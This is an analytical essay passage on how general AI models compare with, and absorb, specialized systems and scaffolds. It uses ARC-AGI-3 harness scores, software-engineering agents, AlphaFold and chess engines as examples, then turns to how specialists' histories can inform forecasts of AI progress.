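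When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, with the cost of each complete run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

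| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper, because a model that retains its earlier reasoning does not have to repeat it.

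Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement without the adapter. Context management alone cannot explain the 99.9%, since similar settings had raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

### Where the model ends

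Under the definitions used so far, Astra with the adapter is still a generalist, because the adapter manages any long conversation and contains no strategy for puzzles. But the weights alone did not produce the 99.9%. A program outside the network decides what the model sees at each turn.

The 62.7% also reflects the harness as well as the model. OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the Standard harness removes something the model learned to use. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning it passes back to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot inspect everything the adapter preserves. Customers can use Astra without building a scaffold only because OpenAI supplies one.

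Astra can also build its own tools. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, and it wrote search algorithms, planners and programs to read the board. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. A person building a scaffold for that game might have written similar programs. Astra didn't need people to write the strategy, but it still used search and needed a computer to run it. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

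Under ARC Prize's current testing policy, a model tested on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 receives the puzzle and returns a grid, and ARC Prize supplies no agent harness or tools. For ARC-AGI-3, it may report results from both harnesses, but separately and with clear labels. Other scaffolds go on a community leaderboard, whose scores ARC Prize does not normally verify. It may test exceptional open-source entries on the semi-private tasks, which is how Land's and Poetiq's systems received official scores.

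These rules were stricter at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when the official leaderboard excluded all harness results on the grounds that a truly general system should not need outside help designed for the task. In early tests, a harness from Duke University had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A hand-built strategy can therefore produce a nearly perfect score without making the model better at unfamiliar games.

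This is a reason to be cautious about a claim by Strands Agents, which offers an open-source kit for building agents. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 inside its harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. Without independent testing on unpublished games, readers cannot tell from a vendor's score whether its harness is good in general or only suits the games its builders had seen. Extra machinery also does not always help. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prizewinning entry in its ARC-AGI-3 competition, built around a small open-weight model, whose best run had all the extra machinery turned off.

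### Software agents with fewer instructions

Scaffolds for software engineering have become simpler as models improved. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University released SWE-agent, which had a language model fix reported bugs in real programs. The researchers thought the ordinary command line suited people better than models, so they designed special commands for searching a project, viewing a file in short sections and editing it. One command rejected edits that broke the syntax. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent fixed 18% of a set of 300 bugs, while the same model using an ordinary command line fixed 11%. Agentless, another system from 2024, followed a preset sequence in which it found the faulty code, wrote several repairs and chose one by testing them.

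The SWE-agent team later released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a shell. Its developers report that it resolves more than 70% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with a strong recent model. Because the tests and models differ from those of 2024, comparing this result with the 2024 result does not isolate the effect of simplifying the scaffold. The newer result does show that a model no longer needs the special commands to do well.

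Training can teach a model to organize its own work. Xiaomi gave its coding specialist three basic tools and no prescribed workflow, and reinforcement learning taught it when to search, edit and test. A fixed workflow would have set when each step happened, but Xiaomi did not train the model to copy one. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* reports a score of 71.7% for the final model on a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages.

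### Training a workflow into one model

Chain-of-Agents, a 2025 project from the Chinese phone maker OPPO, did transfer a workflow directly. It started with a system in which several agents with different roles, such as planning, using tools and checking, pass work to one another. The researchers recorded successful runs and rewrote each as one continuous text in which a single model takes all the roles in turn. They trained open models of up to 32 billion parameters on these texts, then improved them by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

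This is absorption of outputs, like the training on ReAct's trajectories, but with a more elaborate scaffold. The researchers reported that their models used far fewer tokens than conventional multi-agent systems, which use many tokens to pass messages between agents. This supports the claim that one model can learn to coordinate the roles with fewer tokens. It does not show that the model keeps all of the original system's ability. A fair test of that would compare it with the same underlying model running inside the old workflow.

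Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has an agent swarm that divides a task among as many as 100 copies working in parallel. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the coordinating model to decide when to split a task and what to give each copy, without roles or workflows written in advance. The company reported 78.4% on BrowseComp, the web-browsing test, with the swarm, and 60.6% with a single agent. Helping the single agent manage its context raised its score to 74.9%, which closed most of the gap. The swarm also finished tasks up to 4.5 times faster.

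Moonshot compared its trained swarm only with a single agent, so the result does not show how it performs against the kind of hand-designed swarm it replaced. The model's weights now contain the strategy for dividing the work, but a program must still start the copies of the model, run their tools and return their results. A customer who turns on the swarm is therefore buying both a model and a scaffold, much as with Deep Think or Astra's adapter.

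### How much the choice of scaffold still matters

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) finds that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do, which seems to contradict the idea that models absorb scaffolds. The data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on tests of software engineering, web browsing and scientific work. Most models ran in both HAL's general scaffold, where they act by writing Python, and a scaffold designed for the particular test.

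Gundlach and colleagues converted each accuracy, p, to log(p ÷ (1 − p)), so that progress near the top of the scale counts for more. On this measure, going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. They then used regression to predict the converted score from the test and the logarithm of the cost. This explained about 52% of the variation, adjusted for the number of variables. Adding the scaffold as a variable improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

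In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. The researchers estimate that progress in algorithms cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so this saving would equal roughly two years of such progress. But the same scaffold could help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, two models chosen at random had only a 58% chance of keeping their relative order when the scaffold changed.

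Most of the specialized scaffolds in the regression appear on only one test, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the test's. Gundlach and colleagues dealt with this by accounting for the test first. They also controlled for cost, and because stronger models tend to cost more, the regression may have attributed some of the differences between models to cost. The results also depend on using HAL's scaffold as the baseline, and some specialized scaffolds may fit their tests too closely to work well elsewhere.

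The study is consistent with absorption. It compares scaffolds around existing models, while absorption is a claim about what later models can do without them. Scaffolds can help existing models and still be overtaken later, as happened on ARC-AGI-2, where Land's scaffold scored 18.7 points above the best single model available and a newer model then did better alone. Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data over time to tell how the value of scaffolds is changing. A study would contradict absorption if it found that specialized scaffolds keep their lead over each new generation of models.

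Much of the finding concerns cost, but most of the specialized scaffolds also raised accuracy, some by using many more tokens. A scaffold that makes an existing ability cheaper can stay useful after models can reach a given score without it. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now.

Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, when they ran inside Claude Code, a scaffold that Anthropic also offers as a product. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train its models inside Claude Code and adjust the scaffold to suit them, though they cannot confirm this from their data. Such training could put more of the scaffold's strategy into the model's weights, but it could also make the model depend on that scaffold. The model might then do worse in a scaffold built by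 someone else, as some models in the study did in SWE-agent.

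## Protein structure and chess: specialists that remain separate tools

General models overtook specialized systems in programming contests, olympiad mathematics and ARC puzzles. In chess, leading general models still performed far below specialized engines in results from 2026. Google DeepMind has both a specialized system for protein structure, AlphaFold, and a general model, Gemini, and Hassabis argues against combining them.

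### What AlphaFold has that a text model lacks

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) puts the number of shapes an average protein could take at about 10³⁰⁰, far too many to try one by one. AlphaFold predicts where the atoms end up from the string of letters.

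AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version that made the breakthrough, compares a protein's sequence, position by position, with those of related proteins, mostly from other species. If two amino acids that are far apart in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, where a change in one often has to be balanced by a change in the other. A language model that receives only the protein's own sequence does not have this evidence.

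A predicted protein structure is also unlike text. A protein of 300 amino acids has roughly 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, so describing its structure takes about 7,200 coordinates. Rotating the whole protein changes these numbers but not its shape. Ordinary next-token training would penalize a model for giving the right shape in a different orientation, while AlphaFold's training ignores orientation when comparing structures.

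AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades. Hassabis said in a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026) that most people thought this was too little data. The developers partly made up for the shortage by building in rules of chemistry, such as the angles between bonds and that atoms cannot overlap. Hassabis said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025) that the network could in theory have learned these rules, but that this would have wasted much of its capacity.

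AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure in seconds, and a free public database holds its predictions for about 200 million proteins. An agent that needs a structure can look it up there or run AlphaFold on a new sequence. It gets coordinates and an estimate of how reliable each part is, and must then decide how to use them. AlphaFold 2 predicts a single static shape, for example, so an agent studying how a protein moves would need other evidence.

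These differences give reason to expect a text model to do badly, but they don't show how badly. A general model might still learn the task, especially if its developers supply the related sequences and a way to output coordinates.

### How well general models play chess

Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second. *LLM Chess* (2025) notes that engines like Stockfish are so specialized for chess that they cannot do anything else. General models play by writing moves as text, usually after some reasoning.

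Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform, launched Game Arena in 2025 to have general models play one another. According to the news site Chessdom, the first chess ranking was based on at least 40 matches per pairing, and the models had no tools and no program to check moves. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings in February 2026, well above the previous Gemini generation. These ratings compare language models with one another and do not show how close any of them is to a chess engine in strength.

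ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating, estimated from real results using Glicko-2* uses chess engines to put its ratings on the same scale as those of human players on Lichess. The table shows some of its entries. Maia-1900 is a chess program trained to imitate human players rated about 1,900.

| Player | Rating | Likely range | Games | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 1,963 | 1,813–2,112 | 51 | 99.7% |
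| Gemini 3.6 Flash, medium effort | 1,889 | 1,695–2,083 | 30 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 1,864 | 1,661–2,066 | 14 | 99.2% |
| Maia-1900 | 1,816 | – | 262 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 1,783 | 1,410–2,156 | 4 | 98.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks twelfth, so these are not the highest ratings on the list, and the ranges are too wide to say which of these models is best. The specialist transformer that plays without search reached 2,895 on Lichess in fast games. Lichess rates fast and slow games separately, so the 1,000-point gap between it and these models is approximate. With a gap that large, the weaker player would score less than 1% of the available points.

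A small rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. If each move has a 99.2% chance of being legal, as Astra's figure suggests, and mistakes are independent, about 27% of 40-move games will include at least one illegal move. ChessBenchLLM gives the model one retry and ends the game on a second illegal move. It also shows the model the current board every turn, so the model makes these mistakes even when it does not have to remember the position.

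*ChessBench* (2026), an analysis of a different benchmark, gives lower ratings. Its highest is 1,149, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rates Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1,100, compared with 1,889 in the other source, so the two scales are not interchangeable. The analysis also scores each model by multiplying its share of legal moves by its share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the highest score, 0.915, which means that at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the maximum is 19%.

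The analysis attributes these errors to models losing track of the board. Its main evidence is that a Claude Opus model made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of them. But the model still made an illegal move more than a quarter of the time with the list, which suggests that losing track of the board was not the only problem. The analysis's byline is Claude.ai, so it is a weaker source than a paper whose researchers ran the tests themselves.

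### Why developers leave chess to an engine

Training can improve a language model's chess. *ChessArena*, by Liu, He and colleagues, tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, which plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to a program that chose moves at random. But after fine-tuning on chess, a model with 8 billion parameters came close to much larger reasoning models.

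A developer would gain little from such training. If people asked a general model for a chess move a million times a day, and Stockfish spent a tenth of a second on each request, the engine would cost about $1.40 a day, or $500 a year, at $0.05 per hour of processor time. At the same price, the Stockfish evaluations that Ruoss and colleagues used to train their transformer would cost about $10,600, as much as 21 years of requests. Their network was still weaker than Stockfish.

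Neither sum would matter to a large AI company. But the training would save so little that even slight damage to the model's other skills could make it not worth doing.

Searching in the chain of thought would also take many tokens. Hassabis told Patel in an older interview that AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions before a move. If a language model needed 20 tokens for each position, 10,000 positions would take 200,000 tokens.

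### Hassabis's criterion

Gallardo's *Demis Hassabis en el podcast Release Notes* transcribes an August 2025 passage in which Hassabis asks "what do you leave as a tool versus put into the main system". He says that for people, anything outside the body is a tool, but in software the boundary can blur. For example, a general model could learn chess or call Stockfish or AlphaZero.

In an April 2026 interview with Y Combinator, he said, "We don't need Gemini to do protein folding" (transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, 2026). He expects that training Gemini on all the proteins would harm its language skills, and he would rather have a general model that is good at using tools. By contrast, he told Patel that getting better at programming can improve a model's general reasoning, though he wanted more evidence of this kind of transfer.

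Together, these remarks suggest that a capability belongs in the main model if training on it helps the model's other abilities, and in a separate tool if that training harms them.

Hassabis offers no experimental evidence that protein data would harm Gemini. In the same interview, he says nobody has yet found a limit to how much ability a small model can gain through distillation. The two views are compatible, because a model that has room to learn more could still lose skills during training. MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, got worse at creative writing while it learned from specialists in other domains. But the size of such a loss depends on how developers mix the data, so a loss in one training run would not show that the harm is unavoidable.

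In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hassabis also says that developers should ultimately try to move what they learn from a hybrid system into its learned part. His example is the move from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, which replaced built-in knowledge of Go with self-play. AlphaZero's networks still played only board games. A future AlphaFold could likewise follow this advice and learn its chemistry from data without becoming part of Gemini.

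### Testing when absorption pays

A developer has to weigh more than whether training helps or harms other skills. The table lists four conditions that favour putting a capability into the main model, with a way to test each.

| Condition | Test | Protein structure | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task has the same input and output format as the model | Can the specialist's data serve as ordinary training text? | Only the input fits easily | Yes |
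| Training on the task improves other skills | Train the same model with and without the data, then test it on unrelated tasks | Hassabis expects harm | Uncertain |
| Calling the tool is expensive | Compare the cost of a call with the cost of an answer from the model | No | No |
| The task tolerates inexact answers | Measure how often errors make an answer useless, and whether users can detect them | Only if the user knows how large the errors may be | Poorly, against strong opponents |

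Chess shows that a matching format is not enough for a general model to absorb a specialist system. Chess moves are already written as text, and people have published enormous numbers of games, yet general models still make illegal moves. For proteins, a developer could solve the format problem by adding a separate component that outputs coordinates, but that component would be much like AlphaFold, and the developer would still need a reason to include it in the model.

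The best case for training on chess is that it might teach careful reasoning. In the Y Combinator interview that StationLM transcribed, Hassabis describes how Gemini sometimes considers a move, realizes that it is a blunder, fails to find a better one and plays it anyway. A model that learned not to do this might reason better elsewhere too, and software can easily score chess results. But better general reasoning could also improve a model's chess. The improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 in Game Arena does not show which happened. Finding out would require comparing models trained with and without chess data.

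For both protein structure and chess, cost is a reason to keep the specialist as a separate tool, but that could change. A tool call is a bad option on a device with no network connection, for example, or when the model needs the answer thousands of times within one chain of thought. A company that owns a specialist could also start charging competitors to use it.

General models can sometimes do work that requires exact answers without a separate specialist. They became good at programming and mathematics while compilers, tests and Lean continued to check their work from outside. Similarly, a program could reject illegal moves from a model that chooses its own chess moves, though it would not catch blunders. Protein structures are harder to check, because wrong coordinates can look plausible and confirming a structure may take a laboratory experiment. This makes AlphaFold's estimates of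 its own reliability especially valuable. To match AlphaFold, a general model would have to learn to make equally good estimates as well as predict the structure.

### Does a model have an ability if it can call a tool?

A user who wants the best move may not care whether Gemini or Stockfish found it. In that practical sense, a general model has every ability it can access through a tool. Hassabis's idea of general intelligence is compatible with this view. He told Manyika that no finite system can be at its best on every task, and that much of the human brain's generality comes from its ability to learn and to design and build tools.

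If an agent gets its protein structures from AlphaFold, the specialist is still needed. The agent would lose this ability if it lost access to AlphaFold, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale carries what it learned from DeepSeekMath-V2 in its own weights. An improved AlphaFold would also make the agent better at finding structures without any change to the agent. The agent still has to recognize when it needs a structure and avoid basing an argument on parts that AlphaFold marked as unreliable.

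The argument is stronger when the model can write the specialized program itself. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own search programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games, and a model that programs well could write a simple chess engine, because the rules and standard search methods are public. Its strength at chess would then come partly from its own programming skill.

AlphaFold would be much harder to reproduce, since the code is useless without a trained network. A model would have to gather the known structures, design and train the network, and find out where the network's predictions fail. According to StationLM's transcript of the Y Combinator interview, Hassabis suggested that general models might one day train such tools themselves, though he expects the tools to remain separate systems.

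Researchers could test whether an agent could replace AlphaFold if it had to. They would give the agent the known structures and plenty of computation, but no copy of AlphaFold, its code or its predictions, and have it build its own predictor. They could then test both predictors on proteins whose structures biologists had only just determined. A good result would show that the agent could replace AlphaFold, but would not prove that it could have invented AlphaFold's methods, because those are public.

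## What the cases share, and what a forecaster may infer

The seven cases differ in whether and how quickly a generalist caught up with the specialist, and in what the generalist inherited. Olympiad mathematics has two rows below because DeepSeek has documented a transfer and Google DeepMind has not.

| Case | Specialist | Generalist | Lag | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | AlphaGo Zero with search, 2017 | None | – | Absorption, but by the specialist's own network |
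| Contest programming | o1-ioi, 2024 | o3, 2025 | Less than a year | Replacement |
| Olympiad mathematics (Google DeepMind) | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | 12 months | Replacement |
| Olympiad mathematics (DeepSeek) | DeepSeekMath-V2, late 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, December 2025 | A few weeks at most | Absorption |
| Evolutionary program search | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | None without the search loop | Open | Separate so far |
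| Open-weight models | Domain specialists, 2025–26 | DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4, MiMo-V2-Flash, 2025–26 | Set by the developer's schedule | Merging within one model family |
| ARC puzzles | Land's scaffold, submitted December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 59 days, or 9 from the official score | Replacement |
| Protein structure and chess | AlphaFold 2, 2020; chess engines | None | Open | Separate |

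The next table shows what developers have documented as carrying over to the later system, where the search now happens, and how well outsiders can compare the costs.

| Case | Documented transfer | Where the search ended up | Cost comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Move probabilities from the search, and game results | Partly in the network's weights | Good: the same network plays with and without search |
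| Contest programming | "Insights", but no data | Partly in the chain of thought, with simple selection outside | Sample counts only |
| Olympiad mathematics (Google DeepMind) | Shared staff, but no named data or method | Parallel thinking, in an undisclosed place | Poor: Gemini's computation is unpublished |
| Olympiad mathematics (DeepSeek) | Dataset and reward method | In the same outside loop as before | Fair: both use the same kind of loop |
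| Evolutionary program search | Faster training for Gemini, but no skill | Outside the model | No generalist to compare |
| Open-weight models | Answers or token probabilities | No outside search to move | Good: teacher and student are often the same size |
| ARC puzzles | Nothing | In the developer's own product | Published cost per task for most systems |
| Protein structure and chess | Nothing | In the separate tool | The tool is far cheaper for chess |

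In the cases where a general-purpose model caught up with a specialized system, the answers were text that software or a trained model could grade easily, so developers could use reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Chess moves can also be written as text and graded easily, but general-purpose models are still far behind chess engines, so a developer also needs a reason to train for the task.

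In the documented transfers involving large general models, the developer trained both the specialist and the generalist from the same base model. A shared base makes merging easier, but this pattern may partly reflect which companies publish their methods.

The choice of cases also biases the lags. Famous milestones probably have shorter lags than obscure ones because they attract developers, who train their general models for them. Accounts like these rarely include specialists that no general developer has tried to match, or tasks that a general model mastered before anyone built a specialist. The share of rows labelled "absorption" is therefore not an estimate of how often absorption happens.

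### Specialists' histories as a reference class

Reference class forecasting estimates how long something will take from how long similar things took in the past, before considering the details of the case. The difficult step is deciding which past cases are similar enough. For general AI, a forecaster might want to know the traversal time, which is the time taken to improve from a stated low human level to the best human level. Few general systems have a long enough record to measure this, but specialized systems do.

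AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has measured how long AI took to cross the range of human performance at several tasks. In chess, going from beginner to superhuman play took about 49 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Draughts took about 38 years, ending in 1994 (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020), and Go took more than 30 (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). StarCraft, a strategy video game, took about 20 years (AI Impacts, 2020). Sorting photographs into categories was the exception, taking only three years (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*, 2020).

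The median of these five values is more than 30 years, but the ranges are not equally wide. The StarCraft range stops at a high professional level, and the image range runs only from an untrained person to a trained one. Some starting dates are also rough. Early Go programs seldom entered human tournaments, so Grace relies on informed guesses that they had passed beginners by 1987. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project prompted by AI Impacts' question, found that for some tasks researchers had tested programs only against experts, so the bottom of the range has no date.

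If these histories were the right reference class, a general model that performs like a beginner at some kind of work today might need decades to reach the top. Whether they are the right class depends on how the lag between specialists and generalists changes as the general model improves.

### When the lag changes

Suppose specialists reach level h on date s(h), and generalists reach it L(h) years later, on date s(h) + L(h). The generalists' traversal time is the difference between their dates at the top and the bottom:

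[s(top) + L(top)] − [s(bottom) + L(bottom)].

Rearranging this gives

generalist traversal time = specialist traversal time + L(top) − L(bottom).

Generalists take as long to cross the range as specialists did only if the lag is the same at the top as at the bottom. If the lag is shorter at the top, generalists cross it faster.

In a hypothetical example, specialists reach beginner level in 2010 and the top in 2020. Generalists reach beginner level eight years after the specialists, in 2018, but reach the top only one year after them, in 2021. The generalists therefore take three years (10 + 1 − 8) to go from beginner level to the top. A forecaster using the specialists' history as a reference class would have predicted ten years. If the lags were reversed, with one year at beginner level and eight at the top, the generalists would take 17 years.

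If the lag is always between zero and two years, a forecaster can still use each specialist milestone to date the matching generalist milestone to within two years. The times that specialists and generalists take to cross the same range also differ by at most two years. That difference hardly matters for a range that took specialists 40 years to cross, but it could matter a great deal for one that took them three.

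In the games AI Impacts studied, the lag between specialized programs and general models is very long at beginner level, because programs played draughts and Go at that level decades before anyone had built a general language model. Even if general models match the best Go programs only after a long delay, they could cross the human range much faster than the specialized programs did, because they started so late.

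Contest programming offers a rough check. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and measured it at the 11th percentile of human contestants on Codeforces. Less than a year later, it reported that o3 was at the 99.8th. An earlier general model may have reached the 11th percentile first, so the rise may have taken longer than these dates suggest. It cannot have taken decades, because general models that can program have not existed that long.

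Specialists' histories are therefore a poor guide to how fast general models improve. They are more useful for estimating when a general model will reach a given level. A forecaster can take the date specialists reached that level and add the recent lag between specialists and general models on a similar task. This works only if a specialist has already reached the level, and it fails where no general model seems likely to follow, as with AlphaFold.

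### How much a second milestone adds

Linked dates also affect how much a forecaster should learn from each milestone. Suppose a forecaster considers fast and slow AI progress equally likely. A specialist then passes a milestone that was three times as probable under fast progress as under slow, so the odds of fast progress become 3 to 1, or 75%. A year later, a generalist passes the same milestone. Counting this as separate evidence of equal strength would triple the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90%.

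But once a specialist has passed a milestone, a generalist may be likely to follow within a year whether progress is fast or slow. The forecaster should multiply the odds by

P(generalist follows, if progress is fast) ÷ P(generalist follows, if progress is slow),

where both probabilities assume that the specialist has already passed. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5, and the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If they are equal, the generalist's success adds nothing about the pace of progress. Its failure could then matter more than its success. With the same numbers, a generalist that did not follow within the year would cut the odds by a factor of four (0.1 ÷ 0.4), and the probability of fast progress would fall to 43%.

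For this calculation, a forecaster needs to know how strongly the two milestones are linked but not why, which helps because the cause is often in doubt.

### Four objections

Many recent specialists, including AlphaEvolve and o1-ioi, contain a general-purpose model, so a better general model would improve the results of both specialists and generalists, even if generalists took nothing from specialists. General models can now also write the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a scaffold for itself that raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 on problems about what other people know and believe. Scaffolds written by stronger models helped it more.

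This common cause weakens the argument that generalists inherit their skills from specialists, but it strengthens the argument that the records depend on each other. If developers stopped building specialists, generalists would improve more slowly if they inherit skills from them, but might not if both depend on the same base models. The old chess and draughts programs contained no general model, so their records are closer to being separate evidence, but for the same reason they offer less evidence about how general models improve.

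Generalists sometimes lead, as two of them did over DeepSeek's proof specialist in olympiad mathematics. The equation above still works, with a negative lag. A forecaster should then give full weight to the generalist's result and discount the specialist's. The forecaster can no longer rely on specialists for early warning, since a general model may reach the next milestone before any specialist does.

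The known lags also come from tasks that are easy to check. Nobody has comparable dates for managing a company or arguing a legal case. Without a reliable check, specialized and general-purpose systems would probably both improve more slowly, and it is unclear which would slow down more. A 12-month lag in olympiad mathematics and the discount that goes with it are therefore little guide to such work. Forecasters may also have less to double-count there, because there are fewer specialist milestones.

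The last objection is that a general model can match a specialist's score without matching its ability. For example, ARC Prize suspected that training on ARC puzzles had helped general models solve them. In such a case, the general model's score deserves less weight even before any discount for dependence, and the measured lag between specialist and general model is too short.

A score can also hide a difference that appears only when a model gets more attempts. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) measures the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. The benefit of distillation persisted or grew with K in some settings, but in others distillation helped at small K and hurt at large K.

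Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After distillation, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. With 100 independent attempts, however, the original model would almost always solve the easier problem and would solve the harder one about 87% of the time, for an average of 93%. The distilled model would average 50%. A generalist can therefore match a specialist when each gives one answer and still be a worse starting point for a large search. A forecaster who records that a generalist has caught up should also record how many attempts each system had.

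### Scaffolds as previews of later models

If generalists tend to follow specialists, a scaffold around today's model may show what a later model will do without one. A 2023 review offers a way to estimate how much later. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques for improving a finished model, including scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. For each technique, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is

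C′ ÷ C,

where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20.

LATS is a scaffold that makes a model search through a tree of possible solutions. With LATS, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when GPT-4 had only a few examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computation as training GPT-3.5, so they estimated that LATS improved performance by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training computation would. LATS used about 80 times as much computation to answer each question.

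A compute-equivalent gain can be converted into a lag if training computation grows at a steady rate:

lag in years = log(compute-equivalent gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation used to train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals one year of growth, a tenfold gain about 1.4 years and a 20-fold gain about 1.9. Ord also gives a rule of thumb that using 100 times as much computation to produce answers is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in training computation, or two years of growth at the same rate.

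These lags are for replacement, because they assume that a generalist catches up through greater scale alone. Inheriting a specialist's data or using better algorithms could shorten them, so a short lag does not prove inheritance. Ord thinks growth in pretraining computation has slowed since 2024, which would lengthen them. Davidson and colleagues warn that their individual estimates are noisy, and also note that extra training tends to improve a model at many tasks, while a technique may help with only one.

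LATS let GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4, but it came out in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4, so it also was not literally a preview. To test whether results with scaffolds predict the performance of later models, researchers need to compare the best scaffold around one generation with a simple scaffold around the next.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this comparison for software engineering in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that on SWE-bench, new models in a minimal scaffold historically did not even match the previous generation's best agent. The advantage of the best scaffolds was largest in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. This is evidence against a short lag, at least for that period. The report's most recent results show signs of convergence, but AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds are becoming less useful, the benchmark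 has too few hard problems left, or scaffold builders have yet to catch up with new models.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects SWE-bench scores for both models and agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 53.6% with the best scaffold listed for it, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 52.8% with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The newer model scored lower than the older model's best agent, as AISI's finding implies, but by less than one percentage point.

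The survey's scores also vary less between scaffolds for newer models:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

The last row mixes two models, so part of its small difference may not come from the scaffolds. High scores also leave less room for improvement, but this can explain only part of why the difference is small. On a log-odds scale, which Gundlach and colleagues used to compare scaffolds, the difference is still only about a third of GPT-4o's.

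A controlled experiment points the other way. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on two levels of GAIA, the test of general research tasks. The scaffolds were a simple ReAct loop, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that had the model write a complete plan before starting. Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for stronger models. But on the harder level, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model tested, by 28 percentage points. It changed GPT-5.5's score by only six points.

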